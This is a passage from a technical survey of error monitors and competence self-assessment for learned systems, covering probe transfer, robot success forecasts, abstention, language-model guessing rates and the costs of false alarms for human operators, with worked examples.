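The novelty monitors do badly on new tasks, where everything is unfamiliar whether or not the robot is succeeding. The performance of ACE, the output-based monitor, drops little on new tasks, though it is lower than theirs on familiar ones.

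As with language models, an outside observer can detect much of the same signal. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a progress probe on the vision-language model underlying the robot's policy, before that model was trained on actions. The probe had an AUROC of 88%, compared with 93% for a probe on the policy's own activations in that test. Training on actions helped, but most of the evidence was apparently visible in the scene.

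Warnings often came late. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the progress probe had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. Results on a real robot were uneven. The probe's AUROC, a measure of how well it separated good moments from bad ones, was 92% for moving an open bag of candy but 26%, far worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. Oddly, the coffee bean score rose to 84% when the researchers left that task out of training. With only 20 attempts per task, some of this variation is probably chance.

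### When the topic changes

A probe is a learned component, and it can fail in the same conditions it is meant to detect, much as Zimmermann and colleagues' error-trained monitor did on unfamiliar kinds of image. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten collections of language tasks and tested them on the others. Most did better than guessing, but they rarely beat a score that is computed from the model's logits and needs no training, so they may not have found a general signal of error. Probes transferred better between tasks that use similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall.

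Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested classifiers that rely on a small set of neurons. Across five small models and six subjects, the average AUROC fell from 78.3% within a subject to 56.3% when a classifier was applied to a different one. This was a severe test, because the subjects include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, which have little to do with inventing facts. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) stays closer to factual questions. It trains on two collections and tests on a third, where both its new method and an ordinary linear probe did poorly.

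Probes did better when the inputs changed less or the training data was broader. In *HACK* (2025), probes lost less than 5% when only the style of the prompt changed. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 examples from many fields, and these did as well on medical answers as on general ones. Probes trained on long answers worked almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, but probes trained on short answers were about 10 points behind on long ones. Developers who train probes on trivia questions because the answers are easy to label may therefore end up with a poor monitor for essays.

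Probes can also work better on new tasks if they are trained to predict something other than the model's errors. Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes did slightly worse than error-trained probes on familiar tasks for some models, but on new tasks they scored 2 to 10 AUROC points higher on average. This may be because error-trained probes learn shortcuts, such as recognising subjects the model usually gets wrong, that stop working when the subjects change.

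AUROC can make transfer look better than it is for an operator, because it measures only whether errors score higher than correct answers. If every score rises by the same amount on a new topic, the AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold produces many false alarms. *Grounding Probes* reports that its default threshold was further off on new data, even though detection scores were 0.84 to 0.94. Those scores are also weak evidence of transfer because they come from HaluEval, the collection on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word comparison reached 98%.

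When activations are far from the training data, w · h + b can be very large or very negative, so the probe can output a probability near 1 or 0 that no similar training example supports. A monitor that uses a box or an on/off pattern may catch such an input, which is a reason to run one alongside the probe.

Updating the model can cause the same problem even when nothing in the outside world has changed. Each probe in *Grounding Probes* is tied to one model, one layer and one numerical precision. An engineer who compresses the model to make it run faster may need to retrain the probe, even if the model's answers look the same.

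## Systems that forecast their own success

A probe can estimate whether one answer is wrong, but someone deciding whether to hand over a whole job needs a *competence indicator*, which is a system's estimate of its own chance of succeeding at the current task. A delivery robot may locate every obstacle with high confidence and still be unlikely to reach its goal if its battery is low or the only open path is too steep. Uncertainty about whether a shape is a bin or a bush doesn't affect its chance of success if the shape is far from its route. Small risks also add up over a long task. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the robot has only a 37% chance of completing them all.

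*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who knows little about the truck's software has to decide whether to let it leave. The paper defines competence as depending on the software and the context, such as the road network and the onboard computer. Unlike uncertainty about a single output, competence also depends on a *competency standard*, the result that somebody requires. If the truck's journeys take 30 to 50 minutes, it is competent to deliver within an hour but not within 25 minutes.

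Israelsen and colleagues call their approach *machine self-confidence* and propose five indicators. These cover the system's predicted outcomes, the quality of its planning algorithm, how closely its model of the world matches reality, its interpretation of what the user wants, and its record on similar tasks.

### Simulating the task ahead

The most direct forecast comes from running the task many times in a simulator and counting the good outcomes. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, also take into account how good or bad each outcome is. Let G be the average margin by which simulated runs beat the standard, counting failed runs as zero, and B the average shortfall, counting successful runs as zero. In a slightly simplified form, the score is

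G / (G + B)

(The published formula applies a logistic function to G/B. As printed, it can't give a score below 0.5, although the reported scores do fall below that, so a logarithm seems to be missing. Adding one gives the version above.)

Suppose a robot has to arrive within 60 seconds. In ten simulated runs, it takes 55 seconds eight times and 100 seconds twice. It succeeds 80% of the time, but G is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and B is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the score is 0.33, which Conlon and colleagues would label "bad confidence". That label is reasonable if long delays are a serious problem. But an operator who read 0.33 as the chance of arriving on time would greatly underestimate it.

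A forecast made before departure can also go out of date. Conlon and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot whose path crossed a patch that halved its speed and then met a wall. The robot's model of the world included neither obstacle. Its first forecast was confident, and only a new simulation that included both obstacles would lower it. Each new forecast took about 46 seconds, so the researchers added a 0.003-second check that triggers a new forecast only when something looks wrong.

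The check compares the robot's actual position with the simulated ones, using a *surprise index*, the total probability of all positions less likely than the observed one. If the simulated positions average 3 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot is actually at 1 metre, the index is about 0.05. Over 20 runs in each condition, the index averaged 0.88 when the model was accurate, 0.16 when the robot met an unexpected slow patch, and 0.08 when it met an unexpected wall. Designers set a threshold, and the robot runs a new forecast when the index falls below it. A higher threshold kept the forecasts more accurate but used more computing time.

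A new forecast helps only if the robot has added the obstacle to its model. In the laboratory tests, the researchers attached machine-readable tags to obstacles so that the robot's camera could identify them. If the robot had no way to identify the wall, the simulator would again show it passing straight through and return another overly optimistic forecast.

### Learning where perception fails

Simulation requires a model of whatever might go wrong. Introspective perception instead trains a second model to predict a vision system's failures from the raw sensor data. *Introspective Perception* (2016), which introduced the idea, argues that this works better than relying on the vision system's own uncertainty.

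Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, use such predictions to choose a robot's route. Because serious failures are too rare to train on directly, the researchers use two models. The first, a network, learns which patches of an image lead to wrong distance estimates. It has plenty of examples because a depth camera can supply the true distances without anyone labelling them. The second learns how likely these patches are to cause each class of failure, such as a collision. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) also relies on small errors being much more common than the catastrophes they can build up to.

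The robot stores a failure probability for each stretch of path on its map and updates it on every trip. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (odds suggested by the latest images) / (starting odds)

Suppose the starting probability of failure is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the images from each trip alone give an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The combined estimate is 10% after one trip and 55% after two. The second jump is so large because the rule treats the two trips as independent evidence, which they aren't if the robot photographed the same blank wall twice in the same light.

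The planner then weighs travel time against the time needed to recover from a failure. A 60-second path with a 10% chance of a failure that takes 300 seconds to fix has an expected time of 90 seconds, so an 80-second path with a 1% chance of the same failure is better, at 83 seconds. Earlier planners relied on counts of past failures at each location, which took many visits to collect and were no use in a new building. Rabiee and colleagues report over 80% fewer navigation failures than with competence-aware planners that lacked introspective perception.

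### Learning from rescues

A system can also learn its limits from the people who supervise it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give a robot or car four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does | Feedback the system can receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Performs the action | – |
| Verified | Approves each action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
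| Supervised | Watches and can intervene | An override, or nothing |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | – |

From this feedback, the system estimates how likely a person is to approve or override each action in each situation. It then plans both the actions and their levels to minimise total cost, including the person's time. Suppose that asking for approval to cross a road costs 5 units, watching the crossing costs 2, and an override costs another 20. Supervised crossing then has a lower expected cost than asking for approval whenever the chance of an override is below 15%.

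To find out whether it could manage with less help, the system must try a level of autonomy it hasn't used before, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore require it to get a person's permission first, a rule they call *gated exploration*. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) includes this rule in the formal definition, so a plan may use only the levels that the system's current permissions allow.

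The system learns when people step in, which is only a proxy for when it would have failed. A nervous supervisor who overrides too often will make the system look less competent than it is, while a distracted one who overrides too rarely will make it look more competent, because the absence of an override counts as evidence of success. When the system runs unsupervised, it gets no human feedback, so it needs another way to detect that conditions have changed.

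### Whether forecasts improve delegation

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested forecasts based on simulations with 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a robot across a grid containing hidden craters and patches of debris, and could switch between manual and automatic driving or abort the task at any time. For each map, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers randomly assigned some participants to get random reports instead. They also varied how well the robot drove, and everyone did some tasks without any report.

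Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every manual move. Driving the length of the map by hand therefore meant losing about 3 points, so even a participant who could do it safely should have let the robot drive unless its chance of failing was above 60%.

People failed fewer tasks with genuine reports than with none. The effect size was 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, compared with 0.35 for using a robot that drove well instead of one that often moved at random. But people also aborted more often when they saw a report, so they may have abandoned some tasks they would otherwise have failed. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

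Participants took more control when the robot reported low confidence, and tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate. An inaccurate forecast can therefore do harm, since people will hand control to a robot that wrongly reports high confidence.

A smaller experiment tested the quality of the forecast more directly. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people work with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time and could request help. In one session, its requests depended on its softmax probability, and in the other on a separate network trained to predict whether its label was correct. Each task was a single answer, so confidence in the output and competence at the task were the same thing. The first round had eight participants, each seeing 50 images per session.

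| Average per session | Softmax probability | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors that people let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

A second round with eight more people gave similar results. The classifier was equally accurate in both sessions, so the gain came from better requests for help. However, all 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory that ran the study, and they could see for themselves whether each picture showed a cat. A remote operator often can't check the machine's work so easily.

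### Declining to answer

A system can act on its own forecast by *abstaining*, which means declining a case and usually passing it to a person. KnowNo abstains when its prediction set doesn't contain exactly one option. Abstention involves a trade-off between *risk*, the share of the system's answers that are wrong, and *coverage*, the share of cases it answers. Researchers call this the risk-coverage trade-off, and "coverage" here is a different quantity from the coverage of prediction sets.

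Suppose a system ranks 100 cases by its confidence, answers only the top ones, and hands the rest to a person. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 5 units, and each case handed to a person carries a penalty of 1.

| Cases answered | Wrong answers | Risk | Cases handed over | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| 80 | 8 | 10% | 20 | 60 |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 40 | 55 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 60 | 65 |

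Of these options, answering 60 cases gives the lowest total penalty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 2 units, answering 80 would give the lowest total. All of the benefit comes from the ranking. If the system chose which cases to decline at random, its risk would stay at about 20%, and with the original penalty for a wrong answer, the total would be about 100 however many it declined.

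### How often language models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures abstention in language models with a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses instead of abstaining, among those it doesn't answer correctly. At the end of October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, so older rates are not directly comparable.

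A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. Risk and the share of questions answered can be calculated from the October figures. These omit Opus's accuracy, but it can be derived from its overall score if that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This formula fits both Gemini models to within rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk among answers |
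|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Opus gives the most right answers and by far the most wrong ones. The choice of model depends on how serious an error would be, as in the example above. The figures don't show which model is best at recognising what it doesn't know, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. A fairer comparison would adjust the models so that they all answered the same share of questions.

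Changes in the guessing rate over time are also easy to misread. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's general index of ability, but its guessing rate is 9 points higher, so a more able model evidently doesn't always guess less. A higher guessing rate can still go with fewer wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right. A model that gets 60% right and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on 20% of all questions, while one that gets 70% right and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 18%.

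### When the forecast and the skill share their training data

A forecaster trained on the system's own training data has few failures to learn from, because the system has already learned to get nearly all of those examples right. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks got 99.7% of its training images right, so a forecaster trained on those results could be 99.7% accurate by always predicting success. Fresh examples from the same source give a realistic error rate, but only for the same conditions. If all the images come from dry days, neither the system nor the forecaster can learn the effects of rain.

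Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, measured how often two models trained on the same images make the same mistakes. They monitored a person detector with either a second person detector or a detector of body parts such as heads and hands. Across three network designs, the second person detector flagged only 3% to 20% of the test images in which the first had missed somebody, while the body-part detector flagged 40% to 44%. Changing what the monitor had to learn thus exposed many more of the misses, even with the same training images. With one design, though, false alarms rose from 55 to 495. The body-part detector was also worse at catching boxes drawn where there was nobody. It flagged 9% to 21% of the images with such boxes, compared with 19% to 37% for the second person detector.

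The same problem affects forecasts from simulation. If a robot uses one model of the world both to plan its route and to forecast its success, neither the route nor the forecast will account for a wall missing from that model. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment in novel situations.

Rabiee and colleagues use a depth camera to give their forecaster evidence that doesn't come from the vision system it monitors. This helps as long as the two sensors fail on different things. If neither could detect a glass door, the training data would label the robot's distance estimate as correct, and the forecaster would learn that glass doors are safe.

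## False alarms and how operators respond to them

Every signal described so far, from a visibility limit to a robot's forecast of its own success, can reach the operator as a true or false alarm. The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how often trouble occurs, which in a well-built system is very rarely.

### The arithmetic of rare trouble

Suppose that a monitor flags 95% of the frames on which a runway detector is wrong and only 5% of those on which it is right. If the detector is wrong on one frame in 1,000 and the camera takes ten frames a second, an hour of flight gives these counts:

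| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 34 | 1,798 | 1,832 |
| Silence | 2 | 34,166 | 34,168 |
| Total | 36 | 35,964 | 36,000 |

Only 34 of the 1,832 alarms raised in an hour are correct, a precision of about 1.9%. An operator who spent two seconds checking each alarm would need slightly more than an hour to check them all.

The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds that a flag is true = odds of trouble × (detection rate / false-alarm rate) = (1/999) × (95/5) = 19/999

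Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more bad frames does. Even if the monitor caught all 36 bad frames, the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate would rise only from 19 to 20, and precision would be 2.0%. For a precision of 50%, that ratio would have to be 999, so a monitor that catches 95% of bad frames could flag only about 0.1% of good ones.

Real monitors can be much worse than this one. About one alarm in four was true with the three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined, but their runway detector was wrong on one test image in five. If the detector were wrong on only one image in 1,000, about one alarm in 800 would be true.

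When the 95% monitor raises no alarm, by contrast, only about one frame in 19,000 is bad. That figure is low mostly because errors are rare, since only one frame in 1,000 would be bad even with no monitor.

### Waiting for several flags

A common remedy is a *persistence filter*, which sounds the alarm only after several flags in a row. If false flags occur independently on 5% of good frames, the chance that three given good frames are all flagged is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. In the next table, an unbroken run of flags counts as one alarm, and delay is measured from the start of a lasting problem.

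| Flags in a row required | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 an hour | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 85 an hour | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 4 an hour | 0.3 s |
| 4 | One every 5 hours | 0.5 s |
| 5 | One every 94 hours | 0.6 s |

The delay grows slightly faster than the number of flags required, because the monitor misses 5% of bad frames and each miss restarts the count. If the hour's 36 bad frames come in one 3.6-second spell, the operator gets one true alarm an hour. Alarm precision is then 19% with three consecutive flags and 82% with four, with less than half a second of extra delay. If the bad frames are scattered singly through the hour, the filter discards nearly all of them.

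Requiring three flags in a row works this well only if frames are independent, which the CUSUM test also assumes and which video frames are not. Suppose that the monitor still flags 5% of good frames, but each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another. False flags then come in about 360 runs an hour, averaging five frames each, and 64% of the runs reach a third frame. Requiring three flags therefore leaves 230 false alarms an hour instead of four. Getting back to four takes 21 flags in a row, which delays the alarm by at least 2.1 seconds, more than half of the 3.6-second spell. Some harmless causes last too long for any practical filter to screen out. If pale sand around a runway sets off the monitor, it may do so for the whole approach.

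Hospital alarms involve the same trade-off. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, summarises a study in which Görges and colleagues logged 1,214 alarms over 200 hours in an intensive care unit. Staff took action related to the alarm within five minutes in only 23% of cases. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. From the recorded durations, Görges and colleagues calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the alarms that staff ignored or did not come for, and a 19-second delay 67%. Pierson asks whether such a delay would be safe, and suggests that alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing should still sound at once. A landing aircraft has less time to spare than most patients. At 70 metres per second, it would cross the runway detector's entire approach cone in under 80 seconds.

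### Compliance and reliance

After many false alarms, people may respond late to the next one or ignore it, even if it is true, which is called the *cry-wolf effect*. The warnings researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means refraining from checking while it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on the alarm's precision, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong (the *negative predictive value*). False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

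Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction on 32 students in an experiment that later formed the basis of a 2007 journal article. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help. In the other three, a synthetic voice announced failures, and the students knew in advance whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Over 80 trials, the voice prone to false alarms raised 32 of them and missed no failures, while the voice prone to misses missed 32 of 40 failures and raised no false alarms. Both were right 60% of the time.

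| Group | Tracking error before any alarm or failure | Skill at telling failures from normal readings (d′) | Response time, all failures | Response time, true alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 131 | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect aid | 98 | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 243 | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 182 | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

(The paper's text gives the first two tracking errors the other way round, which contradicts its own statement that the perfect aid seemed to help.)

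As predicted, students whose aid missed some failures tracked worse, presumably because they kept glancing at the gauge, but when the alarm did sound they responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students who received them still reported 93% of the failures that the aid announced, but took four times as long as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also reported a failure in response to about a third of the false alarms.

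Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure tracked much worse than the perfect-aid group, even in trials with no alarm and no failure. This was surprising because they had no reason to look at the gauge until they heard an alarm. The false alarms had apparently reduced their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses.

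The experiment was small, with eight students in each group and one later excluded, and the difference in tracking between the false-alarm and miss groups was not statistically significant. But in an experiment for her dissertation on conflict detection, Colcombe also found that aids with higher false-alarm rates worsened tracking and reduced the accuracy of people's working memory.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to regard the whole aid as error-prone, so they distrust its silence too. The frequent interruptions might also have disrupted tracking directly, or the students might have been checking the gauge to be ready for the next alarm.

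Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested the first explanation by giving feedback after every answer, so that a missed target was as obvious as a false alarm. They had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image. They also avoided perfect cues. For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and green ones either 75% or 95%. For the other two, green cues were right 90% of the time and red ones either 75% or 95%.

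They measured dependence as a change in the students' *response criterion*, c, which is higher the more evidence a person needs before reporting a target:

compliance = c(no cue) − c(red cue)

reliance = c(green cue) − c(no cue)

The accuracy of green cues did not significantly affect compliance, but the accuracy of red cues did affect reliance. When red cues were right 75% of the time, students showed no reliance on green cues, even though those were right 90% of the time. The asymmetry thus persisted even when false alarms were no more visible than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to alarms, or may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so that any doubt about the aid makes them check.

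Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found less evidence of such spillover. He combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For each percentage point increase in alarm precision, people acted on 0.74 points more of the alarms without checking, and for each point increase in negative predictive value, they trusted 0.89 points more of the silences. They also checked less as the aid improved, although that result comes from only two or three studies. In his own experiments, including one with 125 participants, people adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence independently.

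None of these studies gives much support to the idea that misses damage compliance. Whether false alarms damage reliance is less settled, and may depend on how easily people can check and how much feedback they get. It is safer for a designer to assume that they do. If they do, a runway monitor whose alarms are correct 1.9% of the time could distract a pilot even while it is silent, when the chance that anything is wrong is one in 19,000.

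### How firm is the 70% figure?

Writers on automation often say that an aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than none. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, where *reliability* means the share of all cases that the aid gets right:

reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all cases

One analysis covered 35 comparisons, drawn from 16 studies, between people with and without an imperfect aid. Most comparisons were scored +1 if the aid significantly helped, −1 if it significantly hurt, and 0 if it did neither. A straight line fitted to the scores against the aid's reliability crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

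Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted to know whether a tool for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others, and replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how much an aid helped or hurt. Their line was

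effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. That sounds like confirmation, but the confidence interval now runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size.

The negative end of the line also rests on little evidence, since only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Rein and colleagues note that without these two studies there would be no crossover to estimate. In both, people did a second task at the same time. When people had only the aided task, every imperfect aid in the collection helped, including a visual search aid that was 75% reliable and had an alarm precision of 23%.

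A later FAA simulation is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of 70%. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, gave eight controllers a conflict-prediction tool that technical problems had made less reliable than planned. When the tool appeared on their main radar display, the controllers used it and performed better, although they found the excess of lower-priority yellow alerts distracting. The study can't establish a new minimum because it had so few participants and its design changed midway.

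Reliability is also a poor measure when trouble is rare. The runway monitor with 1.9% alarm precision is right on 95% of frames, so it passes the 70% test, but a broken monitor that never sounded an alarm would be right on 99.9%. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's tool. Its reliability was above the confidence interval if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, and below the interval if they counted none of them. They tried alarm precision instead, but found no statistically significant relation between it and how much an aid helped.

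The 70% figure is therefore best read as a rough summary of certain laboratory tasks, many of which had frequent failures. It gives no usable limit for a monitor that has to detect one bad frame in 1,000.

### Controllers and nurses at work

US air traffic control radar systems raise a *conflict alert* when two aircraft seem about to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded later. A conference paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no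 association between the rate of false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched recordings of controllers' voices to 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centres handling high-altitude traffic or to 44% of those at facilities nearer airports, and no official error followed any of these. When controllers did act on a conflict, 67% of the time they acted before the alert. The researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were *nuisance alerts*, which are correct by the system's own rules but give the controller no useful information. A runway monitor that warns a pilot about fog the pilot can already see would be another example.

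Wickens and colleagues see no need to change the alert algorithms substantially, while Allendoerfer and colleagues want the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because these alerts interrupt work and may weaken responses to real danger. The data favour Wickens and colleagues on the narrow question of whether false alerts made controllers slow or careless. But controllers watch the traffic anyway and can quickly judge whether an alert is real. Operators of a learned component often have no such independent view, so false alerts may impair their responses more.

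Evidence from hospitals is less reassuring. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They called an alarm *actionable* if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward. They also measured how long nurses who were out of the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared those times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

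| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response time | Ward, modelled response time | Ward, half answered within | Ward, three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

On the ward, the typical response was no slower under the heaviest alarm exposure. Response times differed because a minority of alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or more, which an average would hide. Bonafide and colleagues also couldn't separate fatigue from workload, because they had too few nurses to adjust for how busy each one was or how ill the patient was. The text message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse elsewhere couldn't tell a serious alarm from a trivial one.

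Nurses evidently don't ignore alarms indiscriminately. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports a later study at the same hospital with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms. Only 50 of the alarms (0.4%) were critical. Nurses responded to those in about a minute on average, while the median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes. Nurses must be using information beyond the sound itself, such as the patient's condition, to pick out the few critical alarms so quickly.

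Low precision and frequent alarms are also separate burdens. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African air traffic system to be false. That proportion is far worse than the US figure, but the alerts came less than once a day. The runway monitor in the first example has higher precision but produces a false flag every two seconds.

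All of these alarms follow rules that operators can get to know, such as a limit on heart rate. There is less evidence on alarms from learned components. When the requests for help from Warmsley and colleagues' image classifier were better targeted, people made fewer needless takeovers and missed fewer of its errors. That fits the cry-wolf account, but the better requests also flagged more of the errors, so the experiment can't show whether this or the drop in false alarms helped.

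### Choosing a threshold

Designers can't remove all false alarms without also removing true ones, so they have to decide how many of each error to accept. Let p be the probability that the detector is wrong, given the monitor's score. If a miss costs C_M and a false alarm C_F, an alarm is the cheaper choice when

p · C_M > (1 − p) · C_F

or equivalently when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M). If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor should sound an alarm whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 0.1%. Most alarms will then be false, and rightly so. Low precision is not by itself a sign that somebody set the threshold badly.

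Most monitors produce a score without a reliable probability, so engineers compare thresholds on labelled data instead. The next table does this for the runway monitor, assuming that its scores on good and bad frames follow two normal distributions of equal width. A false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss, and the last three columns give the total loss per hour for different losses per miss.

| Good frames flagged | Misses per hour | False flags per hour | Alarm precision | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
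|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 1,798 | 1.9% | 1,820 | 1,980 | **3,600** |
| 1% | 6.0 | 360 | 7.7% | 420 | **960** | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 15.2 | 36 | 37% | **190** | 1,550 | 15,200 |
| 0.05% | 18.0 | 18 | 50% | 200 | 1,820 | 18,000 |

In the last row, moving the threshold alone achieves 50% precision, but the monitor then misses half of the bad frames. Reaching that precision while still catching 95% of them takes a better monitor or a way of combining frames.

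A false alarm may take a second of an operator's attention, or it may lead to an abandoned landing, a loss of service that Guerin and colleagues call availability cost. Frequent alarms can also harm the people who hear them. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues reviewed 13 articles and found reports of physical and psychological effects on nurses, as well as poorer work.

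The table also assumes that the operator acts on every alarm. Suppose instead that the operator acts on a share of alarms equal to their precision, which is a crude model of the cry-wolf effect. At the 5% setting, the monitor flags 34 bad frames an hour, but the operator acts on fewer than one of them. At the 0.05% setting, it flags 18 and the operator acts on nine. With a miss costing 1,000, the 5% setting goes from having the lowest total in the table to the highest, at about 37,000, compared with about 27,000 at the 0.05% setting.

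No real operator follows that rule exactly. The students in the gauge experiment acted on nearly all true alarms, but false alarms slowed their responses and worsened their tracking. For people like them, a designer would also count the harm from that delay and from neglecting the second task. In either case, the designer has to measure how people use the alarm at more than one threshold.

An alarm adds little if the operator would have noticed the problem anyway, as the controllers usually did, so a monitor's misses should count most when the operator would also miss the problem. Allendoerfer and colleagues propose setting the warning time from data on how quickly controllers can recognise and resolve a conflict. They also suggest a "snooze" function that would let a controller silence an alert, which would return if the situation met further criteria.

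People sometimes do worse with an aid than the aid would do alone. In the digit search, students with the better cues reached a d′ of 2.05 in their first block with cues and 2.39 in their second, but obeying the cues would have given 3.03. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found a similar loss with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and also estimated its own certainty. People combined its advice with their own judgment much less efficiently than pairs of people combined their judgments with each other. Where nobody can judge the case better than the monitor, it may be safer to connect the monitor directly to a fallback manoeuvre and let the operator supervise.

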